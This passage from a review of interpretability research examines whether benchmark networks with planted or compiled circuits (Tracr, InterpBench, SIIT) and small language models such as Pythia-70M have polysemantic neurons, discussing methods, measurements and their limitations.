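Measuring only the final layer matters more for the controls than for the compiled models. No layer of a compiled Tracr model erases anything from the residual stream, so the last layer should contain as many variables as any other. A trained transformer can overwrite information it no longer needs. Once it has found the right token to output, it may no longer need the sequence length or the opposite position. Its earlier layers could therefore have more features than its last one, and the match between compiled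 models and controls might not hold in those layers.

### Later tests on Tracr models

No later work seems to have repeated the count on compressed Tracr models, and most researchers who use Tracr still work with uncompressed models. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) tests an SAE method on four compiled programs. The method identified the parts of the attention heads that belong to each circuit without a mistake. But a compiled model has no inputs that leave its circuit idle, so the researchers had to create the contrasting examples by setting the active parts to zero and adding noise to the inactive ones, which made the two easy to tell apart. The test measured whether an SAE can help locate a circuit, not how many features the model represents.

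Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to recover programs from their compiled weights. When it wrote each program one token at a time, 73% of its programs did the same thing as the originals. They propose compressed Tracr models as a next step, because gradient descent has shaped part of those models' weights. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (November 2026) also uses compiled weights as the ground truth for testing a method.

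### Compression leaves the neurons alone

A compressed model's MLPs would differ from a language model's even if its residual stream contained a great deal of superposition. Tracr's MLPs are mostly lookup tables. An MLP that transforms one categorical variable looks up the output for each possible value, and one that combines two such variables has a hidden layer that encodes every possible pair. In the reversal program, one neuron might represent "length 4, position 1". A simple count of the variables that affect this neuron would give two, because changing either can switch it off, but the neuron responds to one specific combination rather than two unrelated things.

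Compression changes only the vector that these neurons receive, not their number or their weights. A neuron may therefore pick up some interference from other variables, but the layer loss penalizes that interference wherever it alters the MLP's output. Components whose weights are all zero also remain in the compressed model, as Gupta and colleagues note. W can make features share dimensions in the residual stream but not neurons, so one would have to train the MLP weights as well to get polysemantic neurons.

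## Do networks trained to carry planted circuits have polysemantic neurons?

Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT) trains all of a network's weights, including those in the MLPs, so SIIT networks could develop polysemantic neurons. Nobody seems to have measured whether they do. Researchers have tested the networks' weights and circuits. The one project that set out to make polysemantic versions ended before its researchers could examine the neurons.

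### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, researchers first run the network on a source input and record the activations of one node (an attention head or an MLP). They then run the same network on a base input, replace that node's activations with the recorded ones, and finish the run.

*Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the example of a network that adds three numbers, *a* + *b* + *c*. The hypothesis is that one head computes *a* + *b* and a later node adds *c*. The intervention replaces the head's output on the base input (1, 2, 3) with its output on the source input (10, 20, 30). If the hypothesis is right, the network outputs 10 + 20 + 3 = 33. If the head computes *b* + *c* instead, the output is 1 + 20 + 30 = 51, and if the head does nothing, the output stays at 6. Without the intervention, the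 network outputs 6 in all three cases, so its accuracy cannot distinguish them.

Researchers generally write their hypothesis as a small program and decide which network node should carry each of its variables. They then make the same swap in the program and the network and compare the outputs.

### Training a circuit into a network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned this test into a training method, interchange intervention training (IIT). It penalizes the network whenever its output after a swap differs from the program's output after the same swap:

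L_IIT = Σ Loss(program after the swap, network after the swap)

The sum runs over pairs of base and source inputs, and a different variable of the program is sampled each time during training. The loss is squared error for numbers and cross-entropy for categories.

IIT never intervenes on nodes that have no role in the program, so these nodes can affect the output even when the IIT loss is zero. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that should compute 3*x* + 2 and has three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the nodes output 3*x* + 2, *x* and −*x*, and the network adds them. The output is correct for every input because the last two nodes cancel out. It is also correct after a swap on the circuit's node. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, that node outputs 17, and the network outputs 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, as the program does. The IIT loss is therefore zero.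 But if the node that outputs *x* gets the source's value, the network outputs 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 instead of 5.

SIIT adds a loss for this case. It makes a swap on a node outside the circuit and penalizes any departure from the correct answer for the base input, which in the example gives a squared error of (9 − 5)² = 16. The full objective has three terms, each with its own weight:

L = L_behavior + L_IIT + L_strict

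The behavior loss compares the network's ordinary output with the correct answer. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the expected output on all validation inputs.

The strict loss still allows a node outside the circuit to contribute a constant. If the node outputs the same vector for every input, swapping its output between inputs has no effect, but setting it to zero does. In a network that tracks open and closed parentheses, zeroing a node outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs in the median case. When Gupta and colleagues instead replaced such a node with its average activation, the outputs hardly ever changed.

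### The InterpBench networks

InterpBench contains 85 networks trained with SIIT to follow compiled Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from a collection called TracrBench. The tasks include reversing a list, removing repeated tokens and squaring every number. The trained networks have up to four attention heads per layer, so that some heads can lie outside the circuit. Each of their MLPs has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each MLP of the compiled model corresponds to a whole MLP in the trained network.

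The 86th network does indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", it should output "Mary". It has six layers with four heads each and a residual stream of width 64. Its circuit is a simplified version of one that researchers found in GPT-2 small. One step detects the repeated name, another passes it on as a name to avoid, and a third raises the scores of all the other names. Each step corresponds to an entire layer.

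Most of the circuits are tiny. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, labelled every component in 84 of them and counted 120 MLPs and 43 attention components, about two per circuit. They could describe each component with a single role, such as mapping each value to another value.

If an MLP has only one role, whether its neurons count as polysemantic depends on what counts as a feature. Suppose a neuron in the squaring network fires for 2 and 7 but not for the numbers in between. It responds to one variable, the current number, but to two unrelated values of it. Compressed Tracr models have the same ambiguity.

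Gupta and colleagues argue that one-task networks have too few features for superposition. That doesn't rule out polysemantic neurons, which can also come from chance or redundancy. SIIT doesn't rule them out either, because its losses depend on an MLP's output and not on how its neurons produce it. Checking for polysemantic neurons would be fairly easy, since the planted variables are known and many of the tasks use only a few symbols.

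### How realistic are these networks?

Gupta and colleagues compared several kinds of network with controls trained normally on the same task. In one comparison, for the running-fraction task frac_prevs, they measured the difference between histograms of the weights using the KL divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical.

The other comparison used ACDC, which searches for circuits by removing connections whose effect on the output falls below a threshold. At each of several thresholds, Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of the nodes that ACDC had rejected with their averages and recorded the network's accuracy. They then correlated these accuracies with the control's.

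| Network | KL divergence between its weights and the control's | Correlation with the control's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The KL divergences are for frac_prevs alone, and the correlations are averages over five tasks. On both measures, SIIT networks were much closer to the controls than Tracr models were. On most tasks, circuits were also harder to recover with ACDC in SIIT networks than in Tracr models.

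Plain IIT was slightly closer to the controls than SIIT on both measures. Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a firm conclusion, but they think the higher correlation probably comes from the nodes that IIT leaves unrestricted. That seems plausible because ordinary training doesn't force nodes to stay idle. Forcing them to, so that we know exactly where the circuit is, may therefore make a network somewhat less realistic.

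Gupta and colleagues' data on GPT-2 small suggest a larger gap. In the InterpBench network for indirect objects, the median swap on a circuit node changed 99% of the answers. In GPT-2 small, the median was 1.4% for nodes in the known circuit and 0.8% for nodes outside it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's circuit is more spread out or has more redundancy. The comparison is rough because GPT-2's circuit has 26 heads and the planted one has three steps. Still, redundancy is one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, and strict training discourages it between nodes, though not between neurons in the same MLP.

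### Why these tests can't detect polysemantic neurons

A weight histogram shows how many weights have each value but not which neurons they belong to. Suppose four weights connect two variables to two neurons, and two of the weights are 1 and two are 0. The histogram is the same whether each neuron receives a different variable, which makes both monosemantic, or one neuron receives both variables, which makes it polysemantic and leaves the other idle.

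The histogram can also change without any change in the neurons. For example, randomly rotating the residual stream of a compiled Tracr model and adjusting the weights to compensate would leave every neuron's activation unchanged on every input. But the rotation would turn a few large weights into many small ones, and the histogram would probably look much more like that of a trained network.

The ACDC comparison has a similar limitation because it removes whole heads and MLPs. If two MLPs compute the same function, swapping one for the other can't affect the result, even if one has a separate neuron for each variable and the other mixes all the variables across its neurons.

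Both comparisons also use same-task controls, so they say little about how InterpBench networks compare with language models.

### Routing several circuits through one MLP

Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to make polysemantic benchmark networks by planting several circuits that use the same MLP. They designed four tasks on short strings:

- Decide at each position whether the parentheses so far are balanced.
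- Decide whether there have been more open than closed parentheses.
- Blank out any letter that repeats the one just before it, so that "a a b c c a" becomes "a _ b c _ a".
- Blank out any letter that has already appeared, so that "a a b c c a b c" becomes "a _ b c _ _ _ _".

They first trained a separate network for each task to check that a transformer could carry the circuit. For the task of recognizing balanced parentheses, random strings are almost never balanced, so a network could get about 99% accuracy by always answering "no". Their dataset therefore included many balanced strings, as well as strings that are unbalanced in different ways.

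To combine tasks, they started each string with a number identifying its task, padded the strings to the same length and merged the datasets. The combined program runs all of the single-task programs and groups together the variables that belong to the same MLP, so one intervention swaps all of them. A spare attention head reads the task number. The combined network is only as wide and as deep as the largest single-task network, so the extra circuits have to fit into a network of that size.

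Interventions across tasks can leave a program with a symbol that it has no rule for. This can happen, for example, when the base is a string of parentheses, the source is a string of letters, and the intervention swaps the task number. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced these symbols with random ones from the right task. They also used only tasks with a categorical answer at every position, partly because such tasks are more like language modeling.

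### Changes to the training method

Gupta and colleagues updated the weights three times for each batch of data, once for each loss. Anders and Garriga-Alonso worried that this moved the network between the minima of three separate objectives, so they added the losses and made a single update. This worked once they lowered β₂ in the Adam optimizer from 0.999 to 0.9, which gives old gradients less weight. They also gave the IIT loss a weight of 1 and the other two 0.4 each, because matching the program was the hardest part.

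Their other main change was to the strict loss. The original method intervened on one node outside the circuit at a time, so a network might be able to use these nodes without increasing the loss. For example, two spare heads could carry the same information, and a later MLP could ignore whichever one was inconsistent with the rest of the network. No single swap would then affect the output, even though the network was using both heads. Anders and Garriga-Alonso instead included each node outside the circuit in the swap with 50% probability, so many interventions would swap both heads at once.

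The original InterpBench networks may have had this weakness. In the frac_prevs network, Gupta and colleagues set all the nodes outside the circuit to their average activations at once. More than 70% of the outputs changed by at least 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, although doing this to single nodes had little effect. In the networks with categorical outputs, between 63% and 100% of the answers stayed correct. Gupta and colleagues attribute the damage to the harshness of the intervention, which can produce activations unlike any that occur normally. Hidden backups would cause the same damage, and this test can't distinguish the two explanations. Gupta and colleagues adopted the new sampling and the single update for the 69 networks they added later.

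This matters for polysemanticity because hidden activity outside the circuit could add to the unlisted variables that a count of planted variables misses.

### Sharing an MLP without sharing neurons

Anders and Garriga-Alonso considered forcing variables to share neurons by assigning those variables to parts of the MLP's activation space that involve the same few neurons. They decided against it because they wanted polysemanticity to arise from gradient descent. They released their trained networks, but say they "unfortunately didn't have the chance to test" whether the neurons are polysemantic.

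Two circuits that share an MLP don't have to share any neurons. An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so the MLP can give the right output for both tasks whether half of the neurons handle parentheses and the other half handle letters, or every neuron handles both. All three losses can be zero in either case, because they depend only on the network's output after swaps of whole nodes.

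Whether training leads to shared neurons anyway depends partly on how scarce neurons are. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, suggests that a network may give its most important or frequent features their own neurons and compress the rest. A network with a few equally important tasks may not have any less important features to compress. Sharing by chance should also be rare. Suppose each of two tasks has five features, the MLP has 256 neurons, and each feature is assigned to one neuron at random. There are 25 pairs of features from different tasks, so the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is 25/256, or about 0.1.

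On the other hand, sharing neurons between tasks would do little harm here. Each string belongs to one task, so the variables of two tasks are never in use together and can't interfere. If features spread over many neurons, as redundancy would encourage, overlap between tasks becomes much more likely. Settling the question would require measuring the released networks.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks in language models. Circuits made of whole components, such as MLPs, overlapped even when the tasks were unrelated, but circuits made of neurons were specific to their tasks. The fact that two circuits share MLPs is therefore weak evidence that they share neurons.

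### How to test the released networks

A neuron can be active in two tasks without being polysemantic. For example, a network can use the number of open parentheses minus the number of closed ones in both parenthesis tasks, so a neuron that tracks this difference could be active in both and still have only one meaning. The two letter tasks also overlap, since both require detecting repeated letters.

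The way the datasets are merged could create another false positive. In Anders and Garriga-Alonso's example, token number 2 stands for "(" in one task and for "a" in another. The network receives only the number, so a neuron that detects token 2 would seem to respond to two unrelated symbols. Giving every symbol its own number would avoid this.

A better test would be to find neurons that respond to unrelated variables in different tasks, then change each neuron's activation and check whether performance on both tasks drops. This would satisfy Barez and colleagues' definition, which requires a causal effect as well as a strong response. Control networks trained on the same merged dataset without planted circuits would show whether the planting made a difference.

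Anders and Garriga-Alonso had planned to train SAEs on the networks instead, and they noticed that a mismatch between the latents and the planted variables could mean that the SAE failed or that SIIT didn't plant the circuit properly. A good match would be hard to interpret too, because SAEs can recover interpretable features even without superposition, as Barez and colleagues point out. Testing the neurons directly would avoid the uncertainty about the SAE, but not about SIIT.

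### Later networks with planted circuits

Researchers still use InterpBench mostly to score methods that find or explain circuits. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares three circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks by counting missing and spurious connections. Khan and colleagues used InterpBench's labels to test whether language models can work out what each component does. Both studies require knowing a component's role, but not how that role is distributed across its neurons.

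The collection has also grown. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied SIIT to 30 more TracrBench programs and kept the 8 networks that passed their reconstruction check. They needed more examples to train a single circuit finder that works across networks. The new networks don't make shared neurons more likely, because each still has only one task.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses a much larger set of 600 networks, made with Gupta and colleagues' technique. Each network checks whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. There are 100 networks for each of six programs, four based on sorting and two on counting. Their residual streams are between 32 and 2,048 dimensions wide. The wider ones have far more dimensions than such a small task requires, so superposition is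 largely unnecessary in them.

The paper compares networks by how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. This comparison distinguished the sorting programs from the counting ones, but it can't detect polysemantic neurons because rotation is a linear map. A layer with one variable per neuron and a rotated copy of that layer would count as equivalent.

No network from 2025 or 2026 seems to have both many planted circuits and measurements of its neurons. Bereska and colleagues' parity networks learned three tasks in one hidden layer, but they had no planted circuits, and the effective features were counted for the whole layer, not for individual neurons.

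Gupta and colleagues suggest planting many circuits in each network, and also planting variables in subspaces instead of whole heads. A subspace here is a set of directions within a node's activation space. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the intervention that this would require. If the columns of a matrix R are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the new activation vector is

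h = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The part of the vector inside the subspace comes from the source, and everything else stays as it was in the base.

Planting variables this way could guarantee polysemantic neurons. For example, assigning "French" and "dog" to the rotated directions from the earlier two-neuron layer would make both neurons polysemantic without superposition.

Planting superposition would be harder. If two variables have overlapping directions, swapping one variable's value along its direction also shifts the other's readout. In the pentagon, neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, so changing one variable by 1 shifts its neighbor's readout by 0.31. The program has no such side effect, so the IIT loss would penalize the overlap unless a later nonlinear function removed the shift. Subspace training may therefore favor perpendicular directions and produce polysemantic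 neurons more readily than superposition.

*Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025) aligned compiled programs with a subspace of the residual stream of GPT-2 large, a pretrained language model. It planted each of three programs in a separate copy of the model, so no two planted circuits had to share an MLP.

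## How polysemantic are small language models?

Some language models are small enough to compare with the benchmark networks. Pythia-70M, from the research group EleutherAI, has six layers, the same number as the InterpBench network for indirect objects, but its width is 512 instead of 64. The ordinary TinyStories models that Korznikov and colleagues trained have five layers and a width of 256. The available measurements are a count of effective features for Pythia-70M and scores for individual neurons in the TinyStories models.

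### Effective features in Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues calculated effective features throughout Pythia-70M, using SAEs that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had trained for *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, 64 for every dimension of the residual stream. One SAE takes the token embeddings as input, and each layer has three more, for the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP and the residual stream. Bereska and colleagues ran the model on the first 512 characters of each of 20,000 texts from its training dataset.

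The count peaks in MLP 1, the second of the six (numbering starts at 0). Bereska and colleagues give two values for this peak: about 10,000 in a figure, or 20 times the width, and 5,600 in the text, or 11 times the width. The next paragraph of their text repeats the factor of 20.

They don't explain the difference. The raw count of active latents was 21,000, or 41 times the width, so it isn't the higher value. Random variation between samples is also an unlikely cause, because they shuffled the data with three seeds and found that the count levelled off after about 20,000 samples. Perhaps the two values come from different versions of the analysis. The lower one seems safer, since they state it more exactly and alongside the raw count.

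Both values are far above 1. Feature splitting could explain part of the excess, since Bereska and colleagues did not vary the dictionary size or the L1 penalty for this model. But it could explain all of the excess, even at the lower value, only if the SAE had split each of 512 features into 11 equally active latents.

A bigger problem is that Bereska and colleagues call the width of 512 the number of neurons. It is the width of the MLP's output, which these SAEs take as input after the second matrix has brought it back to the width of the residual stream. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE latents, has a similarly confusing entry, *pythia-70m-deduped · 1-mlp-sm*. It labels a layer-1 SAE of this size "MLP Post", which usually means the hidden neurons, but lists its location as the MLP's output.

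The MLP has 2,048 hidden neurons, and each one adds its own direction to the output. If all of them were monosemantic and equally active, the output would contain 2,048 features in 512 dimensions, and ψ would be 4 even with no polysemantic neurons. The measurement is therefore evidence of superposition in what the MLP writes to the stream, but weaker evidence that the neurons are polysemantic. There are only 2.7 effective features per hidden neuron at the lower value and 4.9 at the higher one, and moderate feature splitting could produce the lower figure.

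Across the whole model, the MLP outputs had the largest number of effective features, followed by the residual stream and then the attention outputs. The count rose in the early layers, fell in the middle ones, rose again and then dropped at the end. Bereska and colleagues compare this with studies of intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a layer's activations, which often peaks once, in the early to middle layers. The resemblance is loose, because the feature count rises twice. The SAEs may also account for some of the count's pattern across layers. Marks and colleagues report that their SAEs left between 1% and 15% of the variance unexplained, and an SAE that explains less of a layer's variance will probably find fewer features there.

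### Word pairs in the early layers

Sparse probing gave earlier evidence about the hidden neurons themselves. Gurnee and colleagues searched the Pythia models for neurons that detect compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". They chose 21 pairs whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, and looked for neurons that fire on the pair but not when either word appears with a different word. Many single neurons did this almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases.

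The neuron described earlier, whose top examples were nearly all fragments of German words, is one of these. It is neuron 111 in MLP 1 of an early release of Pythia-70M, so the number may not match the current release. It fires for "International Coven" as well as "prime factors".

Gurnee and colleagues argue that word pairs are ideal for superposition. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion possible pairs, far too many for each to have its own neuron, but only one pair can end at any position. A layer can therefore represent a pair with several neurons that have nothing else in common, like the three mentioned earlier that together single out "social security".

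This may also explain why the number of effective features peaks in MLP 1. In the Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer read the same input, so MLP 0 receives only the current token, and MLP 1 is the first that can detect pairs of tokens. This connection is a guess, because Bereska and colleagues did not examine which features they had counted. Checking how many of the active latents respond to specific pairs could test it.

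Gurnee and colleagues also found indirect evidence in the weights. Neurons that read overlapping features should have large input weights and large negative biases, for the same reason as in the pentagon example. The researchers multiplied the size of each neuron's input weights by its bias in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The early layers stood out in all seven, which suggests that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest. The argument relies on an idealized model of how neurons detect pairs, so it supports the probing results but is weak evidence on its own.

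The middle layers also contain neurons that look monosemantic and respond to the general context, such as French text, code written in Go or patent documents. When Gurnee and colleagues set a single French neuron to zero in Pythia-70M, the model's loss on French text rose by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the same intervention raised it by only 0.2%. Even a very small language model therefore seems to have a few neurons with one important function, as well as early layers full of neurons that each have hundreds of minor functions.

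### How well does a short description fit a typical neuron?

Gurnee and colleagues picked neurons that were good at detecting something, so their examples don't show what a typical neuron is like. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI did the first large survey of neurons in 2023, using GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the model's 307,200 MLP neurons and then predict the neuron's activations from the explanation. Only about 1,000 explanations, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

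A low score can result from a poor explanation. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, note that the language models of the time sometimes missed patterns that depend on the previous or next token. Such misses would greatly affect the scores of neurons that detect word pairs.

Two comparisons on the Pythia models are less informative about neurons than they appear. Cunningham and colleagues scored SAE latents and the axes of the residual stream with the method of Bills and colleagues, mainly in Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The latents scored higher, but only slightly in the last layer. Marks and colleagues found that crowdworkers rated latents as easier to interpret than "neurons" in Pythia-70M. They also looked for the components that make the model choose "is" after "the teacher" and "are" after "the teachers".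 Fewer than 100 latents and SAE error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on such tasks, whereas about 1,500 "neurons" were needed to account for half.

But Marks and colleagues call any axis of a layer's output a "neuron", including those of the residual stream, and these axes aren't neurons in the strict sense. We would expect both results even if every hidden neuron in the MLPs were monosemantic.

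Korznikov and colleagues sampled actual MLP neurons from models close in size to the benchmark networks. They trained the models on about 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. To compare with their sparse model, they trained dense models with different numbers of neurons per layer and no limit on how many could be active. They calculated AutoInterp scores for 100 random neurons from each model, on the balanced test where guessing gives 0.5.

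| Neurons per layer | Neurons per dimension of the stream | AutoInterp score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| 8,192 | 32 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |

These scores are very low. If the judge correctly rejects every silent example and recognizes a share *q* of the active ones, the score is (1 + *q*)/2. The average description then covers 13% of a neuron's active examples in the narrowest model, 21% in the middle one and 33% in the widest. All three scores are below the 0.75 in the earlier example of dates and recipes, so the typical neuron here is either further from monosemantic than the neuron in that example or hard to describe for some other reason.

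GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the descriptions, is probably not the main reason. The same procedure gave 0.866 for the sparse model trained on the same stories, so GPT-4o-mini can describe neurons that respond to simple things in children's fiction. It might still do badly on neurons that are active on a large share of tokens, because it works only from each neuron's strongest examples.

The scores rise as the MLP gets wider, but the evidence for a steady trend is modest because the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap heavily. The narrowest and widest models differ by about 0.10, nearly three standard errors, so the choice of neurons probably doesn't explain that difference. However, Korznikov and colleagues trained each model only once, with the same random seed, so nobody knows how much the score varies between training runs.

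The superposition hypothesis predicts a rise, because a layer with more neurons can represent more features without sharing neurons between them. But a shortage of neurons can't be the whole explanation for polysemanticity. The sparse model also has 8,192 neurons per layer, and it predicts the stories about as well as the dense model with 1,024. So a layer of 8,192 mostly describable neurons is enough for that level of performance, yet ordinary training at the same width didn't produce one. As with the incidental polysemanticity discussed earlier, a network may share neurons between features even when it has enough to give each feature its own.

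### Two senses of "bank"

Some of the apparent polysemanticity in language models comes from shared word forms, as with the neuron that fires for both senses of "bank". To measure how much, Ait Hou and Hwa compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design, which varies the word and its meaning separately:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) in both sentences | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
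| **Different words** | "bank" and "lender" | "bank" and an unrelated word |

The sentences came from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labelled the sense of each word. Ait Hou and Hwa chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses. For each pair of sentences, they recorded the activations of the MLP neurons at the chosen word and compared them, for example by cosine similarity.

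The same word with two different meanings produced more similar activations than two different words with the same meaning in all nine models tested: BERT, ELECTRA, two sizes of GPT-2, three Pythia models and two Llama 2 models. The smallest have 110 million parameters, somewhat more than Pythia-70M, and the largest has 70 billion.

Their lexical contribution ratio expresses the size of this effect:

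R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same)

Each term is the average similarity for one cell of the table. Ait Hou and Hwa found that the effects of sharing a word and sharing a meaning are nearly additive. If they are exactly additive, with a shared word adding *w* to the similarity and a shared meaning adding *m*, then the ratio R is (*w* − *m*)/(*w* + *m*), and the word's share of *w* + *m* is (1 + R)/2. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from 87% to about 65%.

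Much of this probably comes from the input, since GPT-2's token embeddings have a ratio of 0.71 before the first layer. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the model adds to the effect, because the ratio is slightly higher in the first MLP. But it is lower in every later layer, as one would expect if the word form comes with the token and the model gradually adds the meaning from context. When a model reads from left to right, the words that settle the meaning sometimes come later, as in a sentence that starts "The bank was".

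Ait Hou and Hwa's results indicate how much this inflates measurements of polysemanticity. When they applied standard scores to their sentences, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated the neurons flagged as polysemantic shared a word form. This figure applies only to polysemous words (words with several senses), though they note that more than 80% of frequent English words are polysemous. The figure for ordinary text could still be much lower, because their dataset has at least five sentences for each of two distant senses of every word, whereas in most text one sense is far more common.

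They also propose a correction for "form detectors", neurons that respond reliably to a particular word and much less to others. The correction lowers each form detector's polysemanticity score by R times the average score in its layer. In GPT-2, this reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 and 10.4% on average over all layers.

The percentages are much smaller than 57% because they count neurons instead of pairs of inputs. A neuron that fires for both senses of "bank" may also fire for recipes, which would make it polysemantic with or without the correction. Ait Hou and Hwa call their result a conservative lower bound because they counted only the top 50 form detectors for each word.

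However, the correction may understate polysemanticity, because a neuron that detects "foot", "church" and "dance" is still polysemantic even if it ignores the different senses of each word. The lists of 50 neurons for each of 407 words have about 20,000 entries in total, and a GPT-2 layer has only 3,072 neurons, so the average neuron is on more than six lists. The correction also needs sense labels to calculate R, so researchers can't yet apply it to arbitrary text.

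SAEs don't remove the effect. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, between 18% and 36% of the latents active for these words responded about equally to both senses, and quadrupling the size of the GPT-2 dictionary made little difference. But an equal response doesn't prove that a latent detects a word form. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example responds equally to both senses of 232 words and is active on 47.5% of inputs. They conclude that it encodes word form, but 232 words don't share a single form. It looks more like the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied, some of which track position in a sentence and so would also respond equally to both senses.

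The confound mainly affects metrics that compare the meanings of a neuron's examples, such as PRISM. It doesn't explain the compound-word neurons, because "prime factors" and "International Coven" have no word in common. It also can't explain the low scores of the TinyStories neurons, because a neuron that detects the word "bank" is easy to describe and should get a high score from AutoInterp.

A benchmark with a handful of tokens has no words with two senses. When researchers use a metric based on meanings to compare a benchmark network with a language model, words with several senses can therefore inflate only the language model's score. The merged dataset of Anders and Garriga-Alonso is an exception because it reuses token numbers across tasks.

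## Can benchmark models be given realistic polysemanticity?

Small language models have many polysemantic neurons, but their algorithms are unknown. Nobody has shown that neurons are polysemantic in planted-circuit networks, where the algorithm is known. Researchers have tried at least four ways to get closer to having both polysemantic neurons and a known algorithm. One group trained a language model with unusually clean neurons and then compressed one of its layers. Others generated artificial activations with thousands of overlapping features, compressed lists of words from real text, or packed many small circuits into one network by hand.

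### A language model with sparse neurons

The Sparse Transformer, which Korznikov and colleagues released in October 2026, is the model that scored 0.866 on AutoInterp. It has the same architecture as their dense TinyStories model with 8,192 neurons per layer, except for one extra step in each MLP:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

V_in and V_out are the MLP's two weight matrices. TopK keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the output is a sum of at most eight vectors, one for each active neuron. Because at most eight neurons can be active per token, a neuron that fires for something irrelevant displaces a useful one, which pushes each neuron to specialise. The dense model of the same width scored 0.667, so the improvement comes from the TopK step and not from the extra neurons.

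The restriction makes the model slightly worse at predicting text, but a wider layer can make up for it. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and numbers of active neurons. They estimate that a model with 8 active neurons needs a layer about 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 to reach the same loss.

By construction, we know which neurons are active on each token and which vector each one adds to the residual stream. We only infer that each neuron has a single meaning, based on the AutoInterp scores of 100 neurons and a manual look at 20. All 20 seemed to represent a clear concept, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. But the concepts fit strong activations better than weak ones. For example, one neuron fires most strongly on the colon or dash in phrases like "something they had never seen before:", but at a tenth of its peak, it fires on words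 such as "that", "it" and "in".

The model's algorithm isn't known by construction either, so a researcher who tests a circuit-finding method on it can't check the result against a known correct circuit, which InterpBench provides. Korznikov and colleagues searched for the neurons behind 16 predictions. In 15 cases, at most 50 neurons reproduced 95% of the predicted word's probability, and the median was 12. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", keeping three neurons and setting all the others to zero preserved 96% of the probability of "mirror". Yet removing those three left 90% of it, so the model must have other ways to predict the word.

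The Sparse Transformer is also a good example of superposition without polysemantic neurons. Its 8,192 neurons write to a stream of 256 dimensions, so their output vectors, 32 per dimension, have to overlap. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on one layer's output, with the correct number of latents and the correct number active. It reconstructed the output with a normalized error of only 0.038, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest SAE direction was 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, reached 0.709.

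One could also use this layer to test the effective feature count, F, by calculating it on natural text from the neurons' activations and again from the SAE's latents, and seeing how much the two values differ.

### Compressing one layer

To study polysemantic neurons, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of the middle layer's MLP from the same inputs. The dense MLP had no limit on how many neurons could be active. Its normalized error after training was 0.078.

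They then measured how the 8,192 sparse neurons map onto the 1,024 dense ones. For each sparse neuron, they averaged every dense neuron's activation over the inputs on which the sparse neuron fires, and normalized the averages to sum to 1. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of a typical sparse neuron's total. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's total.

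This asymmetry follows almost entirely from the sizes of the two layers, although Korznikov and colleagues call it "the expected signature of superposition". If 8,192 sparse neurons have 20 links each, the 1,024 dense neurons must have 160 each on average, even if the links are random. The informative figure is the 20 links per sparse neuron. They reach only 2% of the dense layer, so training evidently tied each sparse neuron to a few dense neurons instead of spreading it over the whole layer.

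A dense neuron with 150 sources may have fewer than 150 meanings, because some sources may be closely related. Korznikov and colleagues looked at one dense neuron in detail, and its four strongest sources seem unrelated. One promotes body parts after "own", another promotes verbs after "they", a third promotes "again" or "in" after "together", and the fourth promotes expressions of time after "upon".

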